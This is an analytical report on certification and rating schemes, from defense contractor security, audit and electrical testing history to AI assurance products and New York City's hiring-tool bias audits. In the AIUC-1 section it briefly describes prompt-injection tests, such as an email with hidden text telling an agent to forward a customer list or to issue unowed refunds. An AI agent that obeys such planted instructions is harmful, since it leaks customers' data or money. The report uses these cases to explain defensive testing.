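On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to prohibitive costs that were driving innovative companies out of defense work. Cost estimates differ greatly. GAO reports that the department's 2021 estimates ranged from $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment, depending on the type. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification can cost a small firm about $593,800, five times the top of that range. The larger figure may include the cost of meeting the requirements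 as well as the cost of proving compliance. If so, part of it is money that contractors should have been spending since 2016.

A second memorandum told contracting officers how to handle open bids and existing contracts (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*). Contractors must still follow the security rules, assess themselves and accept some government-led assessments. For most contractors, this restores the arrangement that the inspector general found inadequate in 2019.

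The department also asked contractors for their views and received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. This is unsurprising, since companies facing a large bill had the most reason to respond. In the same article, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, made the stronger argument that an assessment records a company's security on one day while threats change constantly, and that CMMC ignored the machinery on manufacturing lines altogether. The same problems, outdated versions and narrow scope, weakened the Windows 2000 certificate, and self-assessment every one or three years does not solve them either.

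The Cyber AB, the programme's accreditor, argued that outside certification by private firms is the opposite of bureaucracy, though it offered to help cut duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. It has an obvious interest in the programme's survival, as does Redspin, an assessment company. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a Redspin survey already had a Level 2 certificate or were working towards one. Some of those contractors may be trying to satisfy their customers, since large contractors can demand a certificate from suppliers even when the government does not.

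On 27 October 2026, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* reported that the department's reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. As of early December, the suspension is still in place, and the department does not appear to have announced a date for resuming outside certification. The pause also delays any comparison of contractors' breaches before and after compulsory certification.

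### McKesson and Robbins: a fraud rewrites the auditors' rules

American accountants took less than a year to change their rules after the McKesson and Robbins fraud. British and American firms had been selling company audits in the United States since about 1890. By the 1930s official guidance described what an audit should cover, but it did not require auditors to watch a company count its stock or to confirm with its customers the debts recorded in its books.

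McKesson and Robbins was a large drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, a twice-convicted swindler. With his brothers' help, he faked a trade in crude drugs, including Canadian warehouses that did not exist. The company's treasurer grew suspicious because the crude drug division reported large profits but never produced any cash. The fraud became public in December 1938, and Musica shot himself that month. About $19 million of the company's $87 million in reported assets was fictitious, split roughly equally between inventory and money owed by customers.

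The auditor, Price Waterhouse, had followed the accepted practice of the time and examined the paperwork for the stock. The Musicas had forged that paperwork, so it appeared to be in order. Price Waterhouse gave back more than $500,000 in fees.

The Securities and Exchange Commission opened hearings in January 1939, and the accountants' professional body formed a committee the same month. By the autumn its members had approved *Extensions of Auditing Procedure*, which made attending stock counts and confirming customers' debts normal parts of an audit wherever practicable. The profession could bind its own members without an act of Congress, and it had strong reason to hurry because the commission might otherwise have written the rules itself. The remedy was also cheap and obvious, since anyone who visited the Canadian warehouses would have found nothing there.

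The broader standards took longer. In 1941 the commission began requiring auditors to state that their work met "generally accepted auditing standards", although nobody had yet written down a set by that name. The profession's members approved one seven years later, in 1948.

Watching the stock count did not stop determined frauds. In 1963 lenders discovered that tanks of salad oil certified by a subsidiary of American Express held mostly water with a layer of oil on top. Inspectors had measured the tanks from above. Companies also continued to choose and pay their auditors. The profession controlled its own auditing rules until 2002, 64 years after the McKesson and Robbins fraud. Congress then responded to the collapse of Enron, an energy company, by creating a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

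### Underwriters Laboratories: the insurers pay

Fire insurers had more reason than most to want honest tests, because they paid when a faulty electrical fitting burned down a building. In 1893 they sent William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. He persuaded them to fund a small laboratory, which issued its first test report in March 1894 and became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901.

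A single insurer would often not have found a test worth its cost. Testing a fitting pays if

N · d · C > T

An insurer's expected yearly loss from a faulty fitting is the number of insured buildings that use it, times the yearly chance of a fire that the fault adds to each, times the average claim. Suppose the fault adds a chance of one in 1,000, the average claim is $4,000 and a test costs $1,000. An insurer with 200 such buildings expects to lose $800 a year, less than the cost of the test, and may not bother with one. Ten insurers of that size together expect to lose $8,000 a year, so they can easily justify paying for a test jointly. The laboratory's early money came from associations of insurers for much the same reason.

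Insurers could instead have charged more for buildings with electricity and left the wiring alone. That would have been difficult while electricity was new and they had too few past claims to tell which fittings were dangerous. Car insurers today have long claims records and can set prices without testing cars, though some also pay for crash tests.

The criteria followed quickly. In 1897 a conference of insurers, engineers and architects produced the first National Electrical Code, a set of rules for safe wiring. UL published its first standard, for fire doors, in 1903. From 1906 it sent inspectors into factories to check that goods on sale matched the samples it had tested. The Windows 2000 certificate had no equivalent step. Manufacturers paid for this, so UL had the same conflict of interest as other certifiers. But its backers were insurers, who lost money on fires and would have noticed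 a run of them, whereas TRUSTe answered to nobody who lost money when a certified site misbehaved.

The insurers' influence did not last. Manufacturers' fees came to cover the laboratory's costs, its formal ties to the insurers ended in the 1960s, and its commercial arm, UL Solutions, went public in 2024. The mark also did not guarantee that manufacturers had been honest with the laboratory. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, which made circuit breakers for millions of American homes, disclosed that the company had obtained UL listings by deception. Insurance is a promising source of discipline, but the historical case for it rests on a plausible incentive and the laboratory's survival, without a measured fall in fires that could be credited to UL's tests.

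### The case against fixing a standard early

Weak certificates circulated during most of these delays, but setting a standard too soon also has drawbacks. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Berg and colleagues argue that a standard ESG method would lock in an imperfect measure, invite companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones.

Their example of manipulation is discrimination. If regulators judged companies by the share of managers from disadvantaged groups, a company could reach the right share and still treat those managers badly. Fixed formulas also permit trades that most people would reject. Suppose a company scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of gay and transgender staff, an average of 40. It could treat women worse and the others slightly better and keep the same average. Companies can already make these trades because existing ESG ratings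 are close to weighted sums. With a single official formula, every company could see the same trades.

Even carbon emissions, which look easy to measure, can mislead. In another example, a small town runs entirely on hydroelectric power from one plant. A data centre moves in and buys all the plant's output, so the town has to switch to electricity from coal. The data centre reports zero emissions even though its arrival caused the extra pollution.

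There is also a theoretical problem with choosing official weights by majority. Suppose three people rank three issues.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Climate | Discrimination | Poverty |
| B | Discrimination | Poverty | Climate |
| C | Poverty | Climate | Discrimination |

Two of the three put climate above discrimination, two put discrimination above poverty, and two put poverty above climate. The majority preferences form a cycle, so no ranking of the issues is consistent with all of them. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

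Some historical evidence supports the argument. If USDA had met its 1993 deadline with something like its 1997 draft, organic food might have started with rules that most organic shoppers rejected. The organic standard has since had its own lock-in problem. USDA allows the organic label on vegetables grown without soil, and farmers who object launched an additional label, the Real Organic Project, in 2018. The Orange Book's classes still reflected the needs of shared military computers long after most buyers wanted something else, and the countries behind the Common Criteria later moved towards narrow profiles.

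But the argument applies only to standard methods of measurement. Berg and colleagues themselves want regulators to standardise what companies disclose, make raters publish their methods and agree on common categories for the issues, so that users can compare raters and switch between them. Much of what the successful reforms fixed was of this kind. For example, the 1939 auditing rules required accountants to check inventory in person, but did not prescribe how to value a business. Neither the gaming objection nor the voting paradox is a reason to leave certifiers unsupervised or let them hide their conflicts of interest.

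Without a standard, a company can also publicise whichever rating flatters it. Once a standard exists, parts of it can be set to expire. The organic law requires USDA to review each listed exception, such as a permitted synthetic substance, every five years, and the exception lapses unless USDA renews it.

How much an early standard costs depends on how hard it is to replace. Suppose that a good standard will be ready in T years, that the market does harm a a year with no standard and b a year with an imperfect one, and that adopting the imperfect one delays the good one by a further D years. Waiting costs a · T. Acting now costs b · (T + D). Acting now is therefore better if

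b ÷ a < T ÷ (T + D)

If a good standard is 10 years away and an early one would delay it by 5 years, the right-hand side is 0.67, so the early standard is worthwhile if it removes more than a third of the harm. If the delay would be 30 years, the early standard must remove more than three quarters. If the early standard would end research permanently, as the strongest version of the argument implies, waiting is always better unless the early standard removes all the harm. Nobody has measured a or b for any of these markets, but a scheme's designers can control D to some extent by setting review dates and publishing the data researchers need to improve the standard.

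### The time lags

For CMMC and electrical goods, the trigger came about a year before the first sales. For organic food, ESG ratings and company audits, the standard came much longer after the first sales than after the trigger. The Common Criteria agreement came 16 years after the first Orange Book evaluations, and the Core Carbon Principles came about 35 years after the first carbon credits. These figures probably understate the usual delay, because they include only markets that eventually got a standard. Privacy seals, for example, still have no common standard 29 years after TRUSTe opened. The trigger for ESG ratings is a matter of judgement, since no single event forced the EU to act.

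| Market | First sales | Trigger | Rules took effect | Years from first sales | Years from trigger | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic food (US) | Early 1970s | Alar report, 1989 | 2002 | About 30 | 13 | Farmers pay the certifier; grain fraud |
| ESG ratings (EU) | 1983 | IOSCO's call for oversight, 2021 | 2026 | 43 | 5 | Raters may still disagree about the same facts |
| Defense contractors' security (CMMC) | 2020 | Inspector general's report, 2019 | 2025, self-assessment only | 5 | 6 | Outside certification suspended |
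| Company audits (US) | About 1890 | McKesson and Robbins, 1938 | 1939 | About 50 | Under 1 | Companies choose and pay the auditor |
| Electrical goods (US) | 1894 | World's Fair inspection, 1893 | 1897 | 3 | 4 | Manufacturers pay; some samples dishonest |

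## Certificates and ratings now sold for AI

AI assurance got formal standards much earlier in its development than organic food or ESG ratings did, but most of these standards apply to the company providing the AI and involve little examination of the AI itself. A vendor can show a prospective business customer three main documents: an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. AIUC-1 covers AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as answering customers or issuing refunds. The customer can also look up the company that made the underlying model in a safety scorecard, such as the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

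| Product | Subject of the examination | Examiner | Frequency | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How a company manages its AI | A certification body | Two-stage audit, then yearly checks | The company |
| SOC 2 report | Controls that protect customers' data | A licensed accounting firm | Usually yearly | The company |
| AIUC-1 certificate | One AI agent and the controls around it | An audit firm, plus the scheme's owner | Yearly audit, quarterly tests | The company |
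| AI Safety Index | An AI developer's safety practices | Seven volunteer experts | Twice a year | The Future of Life Institute |

### ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for management

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. According to the policy institute CEPA, a company that follows the standard must assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. The standard is open to companies that build AI and to those that only use it.

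The standard sets no limit on how often a model may be wrong. Suppose one bank's loan model rejects 2% of good applicants and another's rejects 8%. The second bank can get the same certificate as the first if it assesses the risk, records why it accepts that risk, and tracks the error rate.

*ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a page by Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells the audits, describes the steps to certification. In stage 1 the auditor reviews the company's documents, and in stage 2 it checks whether the company does what they describe. The auditor also examines the controls listed in an annex to the standard. The company gets its certificate after fixing any major failures, and surveillance audits follow every year. A company may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in a statement of applicability, so a buyer needs that document as well as the certificate.

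Applicants pay for certification and can compare prices first. Ireland's standards body, NSAI, also sells certification and asks applicants to request a quotation. It then plans the work based on factors including the number of staff involved with AI and the complexity of the systems.

Accreditors began approving certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, before the rules for those certifiers were published. ANAB, a US accreditor, granted its first such accreditation in September 2024, according to Sensiba, which received its own the following May. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, came out on 7 July 2025 (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). In the ten months between, accreditors had only ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and whatever requirements they added themselves. ISO/IEC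 42006 builds on that general standard and requires competence in AI, including in ethics, data quality and transparency (EVS, *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems*, 2025). In January 2026 the UK's national accreditor approved the British Standards Institution (BSI) to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

A gap of 19 months between a standard and the rules for its certifiers is short compared with the decades that organic shoppers waited. But ISO/IEC 42006 covers auditors' competence, and clients still choose and pay their own auditors.

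### SOC 2: criteria from 2017

The Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 reports date from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. They apply to an AI company's servers, staff access and software changes as they would to any cloud company's. The client picks its own controls and can add some for its models, but no criterion is specific to AI. A chatbot company can therefore get a clean report without anyone having tried to trick the chatbot into revealing another customer's records.

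The AICPA, the accountants' institute, has proposed an update to its SOC 2 criteria. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft adds material on AI governance, model monitoring and training data management. It also covers prompt manipulation, in which an attacker writes instructions that mislead a model, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts its training data.

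These additions are "points of focus", which help an accountant judge whether a company meets a criterion. Under the existing framework, a company can meet a criterion without addressing every point. If that continues, two AI companies could both have clean reports even though only one has any defence against prompt manipulation.

The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will be required for engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though accountants may use them earlier. A twelve-month examination starting on that day would end in December 2028, so some buyers will not see a report under the new criteria until 2029.

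In November 2026 the AICPA also proposed changes to the criteria for how a company describes its system, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). The description matters for AI products because customers learn from it whether the examination included the model or only the website in front of it.

Neither proposal addresses poor auditing. An accounting firm that copies one template for all its clients, as DeepDelver alleged Delve's auditors did, could do the same with a template that includes AI controls.

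### AIUC-1: tests of the agent itself

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The scheme has more than 50 controls under six headings: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Its main advance over SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 is that testers attack the product. For example, a tester can email an agent a message with hidden text telling it to forward the customer list, and see whether it does.

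According to Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, AIUC helps the applicant fix gaps and then tests the agent before the audit. BSI, another seller, says on its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page that the auditor covers the company's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC issues the certificate and tests the agent again every quarter between annual audits.

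Quarterly tests suit a product that changes often. If a vendor updates its agent once a month, AIUC tests one version in three, whereas a yearly test would reach one in twelve. Most versions still go untested, and the certificate reflects only the annual audit. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a useful independent account of the scheme, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the evidence from the latest quarterly test.

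KPMG, the accounting firm, lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the certified companies. Its own certificate covers only one of the firm's AI tools, an agent that interviews staff by voice to collect their expertise. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the certificate is "evidence of rigor" but does not remove the risks.

Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC fills almost every role in its own scheme. It writes the criteria, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. It also accredits the auditors, which a separate body does in the ISO system. The vendor chooses its auditor from the accredited firms. Certified companies can also help shape the standard. KPMG, for example, joined the scheme's advisory consortium when it was certified.

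AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business keeps them honest, because they lose money if a certified agent causes a claim. The fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories had a similar reason to want honest tests. The strength of AIUC's incentive depends on how much of the risk it keeps. Suppose it earns $60,000 a year from certifying and insuring a vendor whose badly built agent has a 5% chance of causing a $2 million claim. The expected claim is $100,000, so AIUC is better off refusing the vendor. If other insurers carry three quarters of the risk, AIUC's expected loss falls to $25,000 and it can expect a profit from accepting the vendor. AIUC has no exposure to claims from a vendor that buys the certificate without the insurance.

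In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The pairing fills a gap, since SOC 2 has no tests of agents and AIUC-1 has no licensed profession behind it. But state boards of accountancy can discipline an accountant for a bad SOC 2 report, while AIUC oversees its own technical tests. A customer who sees the AICPA's name may well assume that the AICPA vouches for both parts.

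Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the joint offering a promising step and discloses that her firm sells the audits. She also argues that the objectivity of an evaluator that helped design the controls under review deserves scrutiny. AIUC comes close to doing this when it helps applicants fix gaps and then tests the result.

The Cloud Security Alliance now also lists AIUC-1 certificates in its STAR Registry, a public list of security credentials. The alliance helped develop AIUC-1, so it is not neutral, but the registry lets outsiders see who holds a certificate, which they cannot easily do for SOC 2 reports.

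### Two vendors with the same badge

AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product counts as one, and with which tools and data. Two hypothetical vendors each sell a customer service agent and hold the same certificate. Each agent faces 1,000 attempts to make it pay a $400 refund to someone who is not owed one, and the attacker's instructions get through 1% of the time.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
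|---|---|---|
| Version that AIUC tested | Answers questions and issues refunds | Answers questions |
| Version that customers use | The same | Answers questions and issues refunds |
| Limit on each refund | $50, tested | None |
| Attacks that got through in the test | 10 | 10 |
| Worst result in the test | A $50 refund | A wrong answer |
| Loss from the same attacks on a customer | $500 | $4,000 |

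Both agents resisted 99% of the attacks, and B's test results look slightly better because its tested version could not give away money. Neither vendor lied, but B's customer can discover the problem only by asking which tools the tested agent had. Zeltser recommends asking this, and warns that a report whose scope is just "the agent" probably does not cover the product the buyer will use.

The other two documents can also vary in scope. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may cover a whole business or a single department, and a SOC 2 report may include the model or extend only as far as the database. Even when a company holds all three, they may not cover the same product. Fieldguide, which sells AI software to auditors, holds ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1, and its AIUC-1 certificate covers its agents (Bramwell (2026), in *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*). Its platform also supports AIUC-1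 audits, so some of its customers work for the same scheme that certified it.

### Safety scorecards of AI developers

The companies that train the most capable models do not apply to be in safety scorecards and cannot withdraw from them. For the latest edition of one scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), Future of Life Institute staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The index covers 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The published score is the average of their grades, where 4.0 is an A. The reviewers volunteered, according to the institute, and the companies do not pay.

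Eight of the nine companies also appeared in the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Winter 2025 score | Rank | Summer 2026 score | Rank among these eight | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 2.28 | 2 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 | Yes |
| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 0.65 | 7 | No |
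| Z.ai | 1.12 | 5 | 0.88 | 5 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 6 | 1.32 | 4 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 7 | 0.47 | 8 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 8 | 0.87 | 6 | No |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, with 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

rho = 1 − 6 · Σd² ÷ [n · (n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies. The squared differences add up to 18, so rho = 1 − 108 ÷ 504 = 0.79. Rho is this high because the top three companies kept their places. Among the other five, rho is 1 − 108 ÷ 120 = 0.10, so their order in one edition barely predicted their order in the next. Only 0.19 points separated those five in winter 2025, so small changes in grades could easily reorder them. Some of the movement may be real, and some may come from two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

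The five companies that answered the institute's survey in 2026 took the top five places out of nine. If answering were unrelated to the score, this would happen once in 126 times. Companies that care about safety may be more willing to answer questions about it, but the survey also gives the panel evidence it would otherwise lack, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai answered and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. ESG raters that withhold good scores for blank answers raise the same doubt about whether a rating reflects how a company behaves or how fully it answers questionnaires.

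Another indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, has no fee to lose by giving a low score, but a company that disagrees with the institute's politics will score slightly lower, however careful it is.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only how well AI developers identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. It published ratings in July 2025, the same month as an earlier edition of the index, and five companies appeared in both.

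| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 |

The rank correlation between the two scorecards is 0.70. With only five companies, two random rankings would agree at least that well about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the scorecards measure the same thing. They also aren't independent, because the index grades companies' safety frameworks under the same four headings that SaferAI uses. The clearest disagreement is over Meta, which is last of the five in one ranking and third in the other. A buyer can be fairly confident about which companies rank first and second, but not about the order below that.

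The scorecards also do not show a buyer how a particular product will behave. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. They are more useful to a company deciding whose models to depend on for years.

### How large the market is

Few companies hold an AI certificate yet. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry compilations that put the number of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, at about 350 worldwide in mid-2026. The figure is rough because, according to NovelVista, ISO keeps no official count. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates for the information security standard ISO 27001 and 1,474,118 for the quality standard ISO 9001, but does not include ISO/IEC 42001. If the estimate is about right, there is one AI management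 certificate for every 276 in information security.

In 2024 the UK government estimated that 524 firms supplied the wider AI assurance market in Britain, 84 of them specialists. Together they employed about 12,600 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. The government thought the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 18.5% a year.

Certificates can account for very little of that. Even at £50,000 each, 350 certificates would have brought in £17.5 million worldwide, less than 2% of the British figure for one year. The British estimate counts a broad range of goods and services, including tools and advice that companies use only internally, and it comes from a government that wants the industry to grow. The estimate is a reasonable guide to how many people work on AI assurance but a poor guide to how many buyers rely on certificates.

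### How mature the AI products are

This table applies the four properties of a mature standard to each product.

| Product | Defined criteria | Repeatable measurement | Evidence that passing predicts outcomes | Oversight of certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, for management only | Partial: relies on the auditor's judgement | None | Yes, for accredited certifiers, with AI-specific rules since 2025 |
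| SOC 2 on AI companies | Yes, but none specific to AI until the new draft takes effect | Partial: relies on the accountant's judgement | None | Yes: state boards and peer review |
| AIUC-1 | Yes, but the vendor decides what counts as the agent | Partial: another tester could repeat the attacks | None | Weak: AIUC accredits its own auditors |
| AI Safety Index | Partial: published indicators, but each reviewer sets the weights | Unknown: individual grades are confidential | None | None |
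| SaferAI's ratings | Yes, for risk management | Unknown | None | None |

AI certificates and ratings have better criteria and oversight than TRUSTe or the first ESG agencies had when they opened. AIUC-1 is the most likely to produce repeatable measurements, because a second laboratory could run the same attacks on the same agent and compare results. According to Sensiba, AIUC updates the standard every quarter. This keeps the tests current but makes this year's certificates hard to compare with last year's.

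The Future of Life Institute could settle part of the question about its index by publishing each reviewer's grades anonymously. Anyone could then calculate how much the seven reviewers agree, as researchers did for ESG ratings.

None of these products has evidence about outcomes, and AIUC is best placed to collect some because, as an insurer, it will see claims against the agents it has certified. To show that its certificate predicts safety, it would also need data on claims against similar uncertified agents, and would have to publish the comparison even if the certificate made no difference.

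## AI audits required by law or promised to governments

Companies buy ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates mainly because customers ask for them. Other AI audits exist because a government requires them or companies have promised them to one. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. In September 2026, six American companies told the White House that they would let outsiders check their safety controls. A legal requirement creates demand for auditors, but it does not give them criteria or access to the systems. New York City's requirement produced few published audits.

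### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", which are software that uses machine learning or statistics to score, rank or sort applicants. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

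The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the tool advances. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of the group that scored above the median for all applicants. The law requires ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two.

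Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 250 of the men and 168 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.42, so the men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84.

Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb, US employment regulators treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but not as proof that an employer broke the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes the figure, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

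### A precise formula with loose inputs

Auditors have calculated impact ratios inconsistently, even though the formula involves only one division. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison.

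Missing data affects the results more. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could shift a result. If a group has A applicants, of whom S advanced, and x applicants are missing their data, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

S ÷ (A + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (S + x) ÷ (A + x)

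Suppose another 100 applicants in the example above did not state their sex. If all of them were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 168 ÷ 500 = 0.336 and their impact ratio 0.67. If all were women and all advanced, the ratio would be 1.07. With a published ratio of 0.84, there could therefore be a clear violation of the four-fifths rule or an advantage for women.

Gerchick and colleagues applied these limits to the published ratios and found that 70% could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28%, which is still high for a document meant to reassure applicants.

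Auditors may also use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. An applicant cannot learn from either result how the tool treats real people.

An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for an example that appears to merge data across all positions and employers. Pooling can reverse a result, as these invented figures show.

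| Job | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales assistant | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Engineer | 80 of 400 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 160 of 500 (32%) | 254 of 500 (51%) | 1.00 |

The tool favours men for both jobs, but when the figures are pooled, women have a ratio of 1 and men have a ratio of 0.63, because most women applied for the job that was easier to get. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Readers can rarely check for it. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the tool was for.

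Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) tries to fill this gap by deriving its own detailed criteria from the law. Access is especially difficult because the duty falls on employers, and most of them rent the software from vendors who hold the training data and the code. The city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere.

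### Why so few employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) provides the best early evidence on compliance. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

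The other 95% may not have broken the law, because it applies only when an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human judgement. One company may therefore need an audit when another using identical software does not, and each company decides for itself whether it needs one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

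Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has judged itself exempt or uses no such tool. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the share with published audits might differ among shops or warehouses.

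Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looked very favourable. Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are closer than they look, because a full audit covers 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one such ratio.

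Even so, employers may not have published the worst audits. Wright and colleagues describe companion interviews in which people in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, hiring tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report containing ratios below 0.8, though they could not find out why.

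An employer has a financial reason to hide a bad audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant sue for discrimination. If publication raises the chance of a lawsuit costing $300,000 by five percentage points, it costs the employer $15,000 on average, so hiding the audit is cheaper unless the yearly chance of receiving the maximum fine is above 2.7%. The cost of a violation is uncertain, however, because the law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advertisement.

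### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcers

In practice, the chance of a fine was very small. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

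The department relied on complaints but received few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline with calls about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. To complain, applicants would also need to know that a tool had screened them, which is difficult when employers don't publish notices.

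The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers posted the results. Department staff had not used their own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

All 32 companies the department checked had published an audit, which made them easy to check, and the department found them through lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. These are probably among the more careful employers. The Comptroller's figure therefore can't be used to estimate violations among the much larger number of employers that published nothing.

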